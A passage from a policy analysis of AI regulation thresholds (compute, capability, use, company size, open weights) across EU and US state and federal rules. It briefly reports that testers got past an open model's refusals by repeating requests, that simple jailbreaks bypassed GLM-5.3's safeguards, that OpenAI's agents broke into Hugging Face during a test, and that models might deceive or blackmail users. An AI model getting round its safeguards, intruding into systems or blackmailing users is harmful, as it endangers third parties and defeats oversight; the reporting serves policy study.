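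Whether this definition applies depends mostly on the term "materially influence", and such influence is hard to prove. If C gives an applicant 38 out of 100 and a recruiter rejects the applicant, only the employer has evidence of whether the score affected the decision. The state's draft rules of October 2026 therefore presume influence if the output was about that person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. The employer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information.

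The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argue that a good recruiter and a good tool will often agree, so the presumption penalises accuracy. That is a fair description of how the presumption works, but without it the state would have to prove what was in a recruiter's mind. California avoids the problem by covering only systems that substantially replace human decisions. If the recruiter understood the score, looked at the other evidence and had authority to decide, California's rules wouldn't apply. Employers can therefore stay outside the rules by keeping a person properly involved, which may be what California wants.

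The lawsuit over Colorado's 2024 AI law has outlasted the law itself. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department intervened two weeks later, its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Colorado's attorney general agreed to a pause. The resulting court order bars enforcement of the 2024 law, or any replacement passed in the 2026 session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

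Lawyers disagree about when xAI has to make that request. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) counts 28 days from the replacement law, so the deadline falls in June. But the order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) refers to the "final adoption of rulemaking", and the state has until 1 January to finish its rules. On that reading, xAI has up to 28 days after the rules are final to make the request, and the law could be in force for months before anyone can enforce it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still on hold in early October.

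### Texas House Bill 1709

Texas considered a much wider version, House Bill 1709, which legislators dropped in March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write a risk-management plan and an impact assessment for every AI system that could materially affect someone's access to jobs or to services such as banking, insurance and education. At least a dozen states have considered similar bills.

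Ball and Ramakrishnan's main complaint is about the word "decision", which the bill defined broadly enough to include small choices on the way to a larger one. If an employer advertises a job on social media, an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The employer might then have needed an impact assessment for posting it, and perhaps for letting a chatbot help write the job description. (Their example is a small business, but the bill exempted users that the federal government classes as small businesses, so it fits a larger employer better.)

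This objection is strong against the Texas bill but weaker against use-based rules in general, because better drafting can fix most of the problem. Colorado's law excludes advertising and tools that a person uses only to draft or summarise material for administrative work. The EU, by contrast, lists systems for targeting job advertisements as high-risk. Legislators writing any use-based law have to make a political choice about which uses to cover in each area it lists.

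### The case for regulating use

Much of the harm from AI depends on where it is used. A model that is wrong 5% of the time is fine for suggesting films but unacceptable for deciding who gets a mortgage, and a regulator can't learn from testing the model alone which of these it will be used for. Drug regulation has depended partly on use for decades, since regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

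Regulating use also leaves developers free to experiment. A university or startup can train any model without estimating FLOP or waiting for a test, and has no obligations until someone uses the model in a sensitive job.

Sector regulators have knowledge that a new AI agency would take years to build. An insurance commissioner, for example, already knows what unfair pricing looks like. Colorado's law uses this expertise by relying on existing sector rules. It treats insurers that follow the state's rules on algorithms as compliant when they sell insurance, lets lenders rely on notices that federal law requires if those cover the same matters, and exempts medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration. The EU's amendments likewise allow the Commission to stop applying parts of the AI Act where product-safety law protects people equally well.

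Deferring to other regulators has drawbacks, though. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the organisations likely to use automated decisions are exempt and that individuals can't sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the legislature funded enforcement on the assumption that it needs 0.4 of one employee.

### Uses that nobody declares

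Use-based rules depend on identifiable users who have a reputation or a business to lose. Fraudsters and hackers have neither and will not file impact assessments, and the frontier laws exist largely because of people like them.

One reply is that the criminal law already covers these uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticize use-based regulation, accept that identity fraud and child abuse material are illegal with or without AI. Punishment afterwards is a reasonable answer to fraud, which the police can investigate and courts can partly put right, but a poor answer to an engineered pathogen.

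The EU's newest ban, in force since 2 December 2026, suggests how a threshold based on use could work without relying on abusers to come forward. It covers AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if such images are the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent them. The law defines the harm by use but makes the provider guard against it.

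That approach works when the forbidden output is easy to recognise. It is harder to apply to hacking, because the same request to find a flaw in a program can come from an attacker or from the company trying to fix the flaw.

### Models without a single purpose

A hiring tool has one purpose, but a chatbot can write poems, diagnose rashes and rank job applicants. The EU defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider describes in its instructions, advertising and documentation. Colorado exempts a general chatbot if its usage policy forbids using it for important decisions and nobody markets or configures it for them. A provider's terms of service can therefore move the legal burden to the customer.

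This seems about right for hiring, since the employer knows the model is being used for that and the developer doesn't. It works badly for defects that the customer can't see. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a user is unlikely to detect a tendency to deceive that arose in training, and that a use-based rule makes no sense against a system that might blackmail its own user.

They also doubt that legislators can foresee what general models will do, since new capabilities may create kinds of work that don't exist yet. The EU addresses this by letting the Commission add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the uses are about as risky as those already listed. To cover an entirely new kind of danger, Parliament and the member states would have to amend the law.

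### Harm before deployment

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when the model had no customers and no declared purpose. Cases like this are the hardest for use-based thresholds to cover. The AI Act's rules mostly don't apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, and no hiring or lending rule would have covered the incident.

Supporters can reply that a company's own work is a use like any other. The EU covers systems that a company builds and puts into service for itself, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a use-based rule could apply to a frontier company that secretly used its model to trade on financial markets. A legislature could go further and list "developing more advanced AI" as a high-risk use. Such a rule would make sense, but it would apply to a handful of companies because of what they are building, which is close to regulating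 the company itself, as Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer.

### What compliance costs

A use-based threshold can put costs on every employer, bank and clinic that uses AI, rather than on a few dozen developers as a compute threshold does. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this makes it more onerous, because deployers must answer technical questions that even researchers find difficult. Some would give up on AI, and others would leave every decision about it to senior managers. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding's argument that a new general-purpose technology brings benefits mainly when many people find their own uses for it.

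Good figures on the cost of compliance are scarce. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the first draft of the AI Act estimated the cost of each duty from the time it would take and the price of that labour. For an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, it estimated that compliance would cost the provider €6,000 to €7,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Human oversight would cost the user €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The firm behind C is both provider and user, so its first-year total would be €14,000 to €22,500.

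But a supporting study found that a company with no quality management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, which would raise C's bill more than tenfold. That expense could turn the bill from an annoyance for a 20-person firm into the deciding factor in whether it builds the tool at all. Both estimates predate the standards, and according to the recitals to the 2026 amendments, the burden has been heavier than expected. The amendments give smaller companies a simplified documentation form, and quality management must be proportionate to the company's size. C's cost should therefore be nearer the total without the setup expense, though nobody can be sure until companies start to comply.

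Colorado has no comparable estimate. Crenshaw complains that the state published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. For a rough calculation, suppose C screens 2,000 applicants a year and the firm rejects 1,950 of them. Software can send the notices. If one rejected applicant in twenty requests a human review, and each review takes half an hour, the firm would spend about 49 hours a year on reviews, on top of setting up the process. The cost grows with the number of people affected, and the harm does too, roughly.

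The Texas bill and Colorado's final law both used a use-based trigger, but the Texas bill required a plan and an assessment for each system, while Colorado's law mostly requires notices and a review of decisions. Much of the cost that critics attribute to regulating use comes from duties like these rather than from the trigger itself. The drawback of Colorado's lighter duties is that no one now has to check a hiring tool for bias before using it.

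### The four models under a use test

| Model | EU high-risk rules | Colorado's law | Who owes the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: closed, general-purpose | Not by itself | Exempt as a chatbot, if its terms forbid important decisions | Any customer that uses it for a listed purpose |
| B: open-weight, strong at hacking | Not by itself | Not by itself | Anyone who uses it for a listed purpose |
| C: screens job applicants | High-risk | Covered | The 20-person firm |
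| D: protein design | Not listed | Not covered, as it uses no personal data | Nobody |

Of the four, a use-based threshold directly covers only C, and no other trigger covers C for the harm it is likely to do. C falls far below every compute threshold, and a hacking test would catch it only because of B's skills. California would probably exempt C because the firm is small, but Colorado has no size exemption.

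The EU rules and Colorado's law barely cover B, because its developer has declared no purpose and the people most likely to misuse its hacking skills won't declare one either. A is in a similar position, though its developer can see what customers do with it and cut them off. D's university has no obligations under either law while researchers use the model to design proteins. If one of them used it to design a toxin, only criminal law would apply, after the fact.

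## What happens to small firms, and should company size be the trigger?

Europe's use-based rules would require the 20-person firm behind Model C to manage risks and keep technical documents much as a multinational with its own legal department would. To spare firms like this, lawmakers can add a company-size test to another trigger or make company size the trigger itself.

### Why the same duty costs a small firm more

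Small firms suffer most from duties whose cost doesn't depend on sales. Writing a safety policy, for example, takes about as much work for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million, so its cost is a larger share of the smaller company's revenue.

A hypothetical law requires every covered developer to employ four specialists, at $350,000 each per year including overheads, and to buy a $600,000 audit every year. Each developer would pay $2 million a year to comply.

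| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% |
| $100 million | 2% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% |

If the smallest of these companies had been making a 10% profit, the law would turn its $1 million profit into a $1 million loss.

A licence adds the cost of waiting for approval. A startup that spends $3 million a month and can't sell its product for six months uses up $18 million, nine times the yearly cost of the paperwork. A large company can keep selling its older models in the meantime.

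Lawmakers can tie some costs to size. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and at 30% for repeat offences. Its successor, SB 53, caps them at $1 million per violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

### How compute, capability and use rules treat small firms

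A high compute threshold exempts nearly all small firms, because few can afford to cross it. Under the European Commission's assumptions about the Nvidia H100 chip, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, which would cost about $112 million at $2 per chip-hour. The hypothetical $2 million a year for paperwork is under 2% of that, so a developer that can afford the run can probably afford the paperwork too.

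This protection weakens as chips get cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, the same run will cost about $51 million in three years. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 costs about $11 million now, which a well-funded startup can afford.

A capability threshold can cover a small firm with an efficient model, and even a small firm that is exempt may have to pay for expensive tests to find that out.

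Use-based rules reach the smallest firms of all, since an employer or clinic can use AI for a listed purpose without training anything.

### Training cost in SB 1047

SB 1047 used the cost of training to spare smaller developers. An earlier draft covered models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP and any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* describes how legislators then replaced the performance test with a cost condition. The later text, copied in AGORA's database as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, required both more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million at average cloud prices.

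The change mattered most for future startups. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a firm could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP by using about 4×10^24 FLOP three years later. The earlier draft would have covered that firm, but the later one would have exempted it however capable its model was.

The cost condition would also have left larger training runs outside the law as chips got cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs slightly more than $100 million, so the compute and cost conditions would have covered nearly the same models at first. After three years of falling chip prices, a developer could have used nearly 2×10^26 FLOP before spending $100 million. According to Inside Global Tech, a state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027 but not the dollar figure, which would have risen with inflation. Over the same period, better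 methods would have reduced the compute a developer needed to reach a dangerous capability.

*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by the bill's campaigners, stressed that it would apply to an extremely small set of developers. Governor Newsom criticised this narrow scope in his veto message, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

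### Revenue in SB 53, New York and Illinois

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which gives smaller developers lighter duties. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer.

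Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses and release date. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law's civil fines also apply only to large developers, so smaller ones face none for neglecting their duties.

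Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents of the bill. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits.

New York now uses the same test. Its law originally combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The 2026 amendment used California's revenue figure instead, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

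New York requires more of large developers than California does. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years, and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This is registration with a fee, which only companies above the revenue threshold pay. If the regulator divided its costs equally, a company with just over $500 million in revenue would pay as much as Google.

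Illinois followed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it is the first state to require a yearly independent audit. In the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify. The signed law kept the revenue test, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

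All three states use the same size test, although Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as a patchwork. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that these states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market.

A company's revenue last year can be a poor guide to what it can afford or what it is building. A startup that has raised $2 billion but has no product on sale counts as small. The affiliate rule may cover some of these startups. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that affiliates could include major investors. But the law defines an affiliate by control, so an investor with a small stake and no say in running the company shouldn't count.

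### The investors' case for revenue

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025), Appenzeller and Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argue that revenue thresholds are the fairest way to spare startups. Their first objection to cost thresholds is that a model's cost is hard to determine. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another spent $40 million training, it is unclear whether the fine-tuned model cost $10 million or $50 million. Distillation makes the cost even harder to determine. They estimate that the final run behind one distilled DeepSeek model cost under $1,000, but that all the research behind it, including Meta's, cost closer to $1 billion.

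They also estimate that up to 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final run, in experiments and failed attempts. A startup could therefore pass $100 million in spending long before it had a product. Once it has revenue from customers, it can better afford lawyers and auditors.

The point about ability to pay is a good one, and three states have in effect accepted it. The cost argument is weaker against SB 1047, which would have counted only the market price of the compute used for the model, not spending on experiments or salaries.

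Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, so its funds gain when the law exempts them. That may help explain why Appenzeller and Perault favor such high thresholds, though it doesn't make their argument wrong. They say a Colorado proposal to exempt developers with revenue below $5 million sets the limit far too low, and suggest borrowing a $550 billion cutoff from a bill on market power in technology. They also think a $100 billion revenue threshold proposed in Texas would separate startups from large platforms. In May 2025, when they wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned far less than that a year, so the Texas threshold would have exempted two of the companies that frontier laws most need to cover.

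### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use spending rather than the model as the trigger. Their draft covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must aim, openly or foreseeably, at models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. They estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier.

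The figure is an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or require both a spending test and a compute test. They could also use a single large model as the trigger for covering a company, then regulate all its risky activities.

A threshold based on spending avoids several problems with counting FLOP. Failed runs, synthetic data and experiments all cost money, so they count without special rules. But accountants would have to decide how much of an engineer's salary to count if the engineer works on both a chatbot and an advertising system. With a threshold of $1 billion, disputes like this would affect only the few companies close to it.

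Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law attaches many duties to the bank itself, often depending on its size. A widely used AI system also needs constant attention, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it. Drugs, by contrast, take years to develop and rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

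A company-wide duty could also cover dangers that no single model creates. A thief might steal the details of a much better training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might combine a highly autonomous model that lacks knowledge of pathogens with a weaker one that has it.

A trigger based on company size would also apply early. It would have covered OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI's spending was known long before anyone tested what those agents could do. Regulators also wouldn't need to decide when a modified model counts as new, since the company could report at regular intervals on everything it was training or running.

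Company size is a better guide to potential damage in banking than in AI. A small bank's collapse usually does little damage, but a small company that released a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen could do as much damage as a large one.

### A blueprint with two conditions

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a federal law with both a compute threshold and a spending threshold. The proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training all its models. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

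The duties are much heavier than those in the state laws. Federal examiners would test models and inspect safety practices, and one team would work like the Federal Reserve's standing supervisors at the largest banks. The government could halt dangerous work in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials went to court.

Suppose a startup trains one model with 1.2×10^26 FLOP for about $135 million. That year, it spends $400 million on research, including the training run, and sells $20 million worth of services.

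| Rule | Money test | The startup |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Compute for the model worth over $100 million | Covered |
| California, New York and Illinois | Revenue over $500 million last year, with affiliates | Lighter duties only |
| ARI's blueprint | At least $100 million on training in the past year | Covered |
| Company-based draft | Over $1 billion a year on general AI research | Not covered |

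ARI's proposal would subject this startup to federal examination, while California would require only a short report and notice of serious incidents. That is hard to reconcile with the principle that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. ARI would cover such a company because it believes the most serious risks are concentrated among the few well-resourced developers training the largest models, and this startup has trained one of those models.

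Meeting a size test can also benefit a company. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, would define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations or with over $100 million of compute. It would shield developers of such models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. Because a model has to meet only one of the two tests, more companies could claim the shield than if it had to meet both.

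### Rich and harmless, small and dangerous

A revenue test alone would cover large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI, but adding a compute test exempts most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid the problem by counting only spending on general-purpose AI. Some covered companies might still build nothing dangerous, but reporting would cost them a tiny share of their budgets. Requiring a licence for each release would be harder to justify on company size alone.

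Small firms with dangerous models are the bigger problem. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told legislators that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek and the California Report's warning against thresholds based on the developer.

That warning concerned general measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, and SB 53 also uses compute. But the trade groups are right about small firms. The law's findings state that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, which may require new legislation. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

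Ball and Ramakrishnan call this objection perhaps more concerning than evasion. They think the largest developers will still need special rules if dangerous abilities spread widely, because the newest risks will appear at those firms first. For everyone else, they admit they have no very good answer. They think strict limits on possessing powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they favour investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

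### Splitting the company

A developer could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among several subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already handle such schemes. Banking law, for example, has tests for whether companies are under common control, and labour law can treat linked businesses as one employer. A sudden division would also be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

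The state laws have the same defence, since they add up the revenue of all companies under common control. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group of people acting in concert, which might reach two independent firms that agree to share the training of one model. Without such an agreement, a firm that builds on another's released model remains a separate small firm under any rule about corporate structure.

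Few companies would have much reason to split up. At $500 million in revenue, the hypothetical $2 million cost is 0.4% of sales, and reorganising could easily cost more.

### Do large companies want these rules?

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Large AI companies may welcome expensive rules because their rivals can't afford them. The $2 million duty would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.01% of its sales, while a competitor with $10 million in revenue would lose 20%.

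This argument is strong against a licence that every developer needs and against low compute thresholds that never rise. It is much weaker against a law that exempts smaller competitors. Anthropic, a large developer, supported SB 53 and its lighter treatment of smaller companies. Some of the largest technology companies belong to the trade groups that complained about the exemption. Extending the law to small developers would suit those companies, though the groups also asked for milder penalties and better protection of trade secrets, which would help any covered company.

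Anthropic had an interest too. It told legislators in a letter that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and create a level playing field. Such a law costs least for companies that already comply and most for large rivals that don't. A regulator can still want a level playing field, since without a law careful companies bear costs that their competitors avoid.

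Exemptions from licensing deserve as much suspicion as licensing duties. Startup investors benefit from a high revenue threshold, much as incumbents benefit from having none, and both can present their interest as concern for competition or safety. It helps to identify which specific companies a proposed threshold would cover before debating the principle behind it.

### The makers of the four models

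| Maker | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California, New York and Illinois | ARI's blueprint | Company-based draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: company with billions in revenue | Covered | Large frontier developer | Covered | Almost certainly covered |
| B: open-weight developer | Not covered | Not covered for B | Not covered for B | Depends on its total spending |
| C: 20-person firm | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
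| D: university | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Model A's final run would cost about $337 million at $2 per chip-hour. If that is only a tenth of the model's development cost, as Appenzeller and Perault suggest it can be, its maker spent over $3 billion, well above the company-based threshold.

Training Model B would cost only about $9 million, so its size is weak evidence of who built it. If a small startup built B, every rule in the table would exempt the startup. If a giant internet company built it as a side project, the company-based draft would cover that company, and regulators could ask about B's hacking capabilities before anyone downloads it. The state laws would cover the company only if it had also trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and even then its safety framework would have to address only its frontier models, not B.

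The firm behind C falls outside all these rules because of its size and its small training run, but it will still have duties to job applicants once Europe's high-risk rules apply. D's university would fall outside the state laws and the company-based draft even if it were rich, because D isn't a general-purpose model. New York also exempts academic research by the state's accredited universities, whatever models they train.

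## What happens to each threshold when model weights are public?

If Model B proves dangerous, its developer can take the weights off the public website, but people who already have a copy will keep it. They can run B on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask for, block an abuser or install a fix. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, calls the risk of misuse from releasing a dangerous open model "persistent and irreversible".

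Most of a closed model's safeguards are outside its weights. The company runs filters and monitoring on its own servers and bans customers who break its rules. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can usually remove that training, though this is often unnecessary. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

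Z.ai, another Chinese company, released the open model GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic makes Claude, so it has a reason to publicise this. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar result from SaferAI, a nonprofit. Z.ai's previous model refused none of SaferAI's hacking or risky biology tasks.

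A regulator that licenses a closed model can add conditions later or revoke the licence, but for an open model the most important decision comes before release.

### Compute, capability and use after release

A compute threshold can apply before release, but it works badly for modified versions. Removing B's refusals or training it further on hacking might take no more than the 10^22 FLOP used for C. That is far below the EU's threshold for making a modifier responsible, which is a third of B's original compute.

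Small modifications also add up. Suppose five groups improve B one after another, each using a quarter of B's original compute. The final model's training compute totals 1.8×10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's threshold, but no group has crossed the one-third line.

A capability threshold has to apply before release, and the test has to allow for what other people will do to the model afterwards. Besides the usual efforts to draw out the model's best performance, testers should try fine-tuning it themselves. Attackers will still have years to use methods not yet invented, so the regulator needs a wider safety margin than it would for a closed model. Heim and Koessler estimate that later improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times the original training compute, which gives some idea of how wide the margin should be.

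The threshold's consequences differ too. OpenAI released Astra, which had reached the company's highest cyber level, by adding stronger protections. An open developer whose model got the same score couldn't add protections that last. A rule that demands adequate safeguards above a certain capability is therefore close to a ban on open release above it. (A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo than a refusal. That probably suits biology better than hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill.)

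Making weights public does little to weaken use-based rules where users obey the law. The firm behind C owes job applicants the same care whether it rents a model or downloads one, and downloading lets it keep their data on its own computers. But a closed developer can enforce terms of use that also stop people who would ignore the law, and nobody can enforce those terms once the weights are public.

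A trigger based on company size can cover a large developer before the developer publishes anything, but it can't do much about the thousands of people who might modify the model later.

### Europe's relief for open models

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation for regulators and a guide for companies that build on the model. It can skip both if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information about use. The developer must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

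The Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret "open-source" strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires companies with very many users to get separate permission. A developer that charges for the model also loses the relief. Developers don't have to publish the training data itself, and few do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases supplied the details about data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

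The EU AI Act's relief for open models ends at the systemic-risk tier, so above 10^25 FLOP an open model's developer has the same duties as a closed one's. The Act's preamble says early notification is especially valuable for open models, because compliance may be harder to arrange after release. Some of the duties fit open models poorly. Protecting the weights from theft makes sense only until the developer releases them, and incident reporting is difficult for a developer that can't see how people use its model, since it will learn of most incidents from news reports.

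Crossing the systemic-risk threshold therefore adds more work for an open developer than for a closed one. Model B, at 8×10^24 FLOP, needs only the copyright policy and the data summary, assuming its licence qualifies. If synthetic data pushed it over the threshold, its developer would go from those two documents to the full systemic-risk duties, while a closed developer of the same size would already have the ordinary documentation.

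The Act exempts many open-source systems but not high-risk ones, so C would owe the duties for its hiring tool even if it gave the tool away.

### The American exclusion

The White House framework of August 2026 covers only closed models. It states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). This exclusion may not last, since officials told industry executives at the preview meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

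Some open developers see the exclusion as a disadvantage. Fortune (2026) reported that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model, and that some worried about customers moving to closed models that look "government-approved". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, offered a political explanation for the exclusion in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, saying that the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than competition from Chinese models.

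Whatever the motive, the result is odd as safety policy because the framework allows review of Model A, which its developer can monitor and withdraw, but not of Model B, which nobody can recall.

### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models on a general index of model performance. It takes an open model's score and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

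The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. Measured this way, it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. It is also counted from the closed model's public release, and companies may have had equally good models in private for some time before that.

Open models are further behind at hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put the gap at six to seven months on an index kept by Epoch AI, where the best open model was GLM-5.3. In July, AISI had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on 70 separate hacking tasks, but in a simulated break-in to a company network it got only about as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

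Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are, because developers can train on the published questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

B is about a year behind at hacking, so on Barry's figures the best open models are already several months past it.

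### What a limit on closed models buys

If a government licenses only closed models, attackers can wait for an open one. In June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the week after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled two strong American models at carrying out tasks and cost roughly half as much to run.

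The withdrawal still kept some hacking capability from attackers. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. That lead didn't last long. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and by September Fasano and colleagues were comparing its ability to build complete attacks with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

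A few months can help a lot if defenders use them. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a fix protects people only after they install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment on Firefox, in which GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

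Licensing closed models might provide more time than these gaps suggest. If open developers rely on distilling the newest closed models, a licence that delays those models would also delay the open models distilled from them. The size of this effect depends on how much of the open developers' progress comes from distillation, which outsiders can't measure well.

The problem is harder because the best open models are Chinese. US licensing can't stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing weights. If Congress extended licensing to open models, the law would apply to Ergo but not to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is stronger. Americans who wanted an open model would have one more reason to choose a Chinese one, and attackers would lose very little.

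This is a serious objection, but it depends on how American and Chinese open models currently compare at hacking. If an American company were about to publish weights far better at hacking than any Chinese release, a licence requirement would again keep from attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Chinese developers also show some caution. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

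### The case for open weights

Outside researchers can study an open model in ways that a closed one doesn't allow. AISI warns about open models, but its own Model Transparency team uses them for safety research that needs access to the weights. Users also get a model that no company can alter or withdraw. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and licenses the models so that the recordings stay with the communities that provided them.

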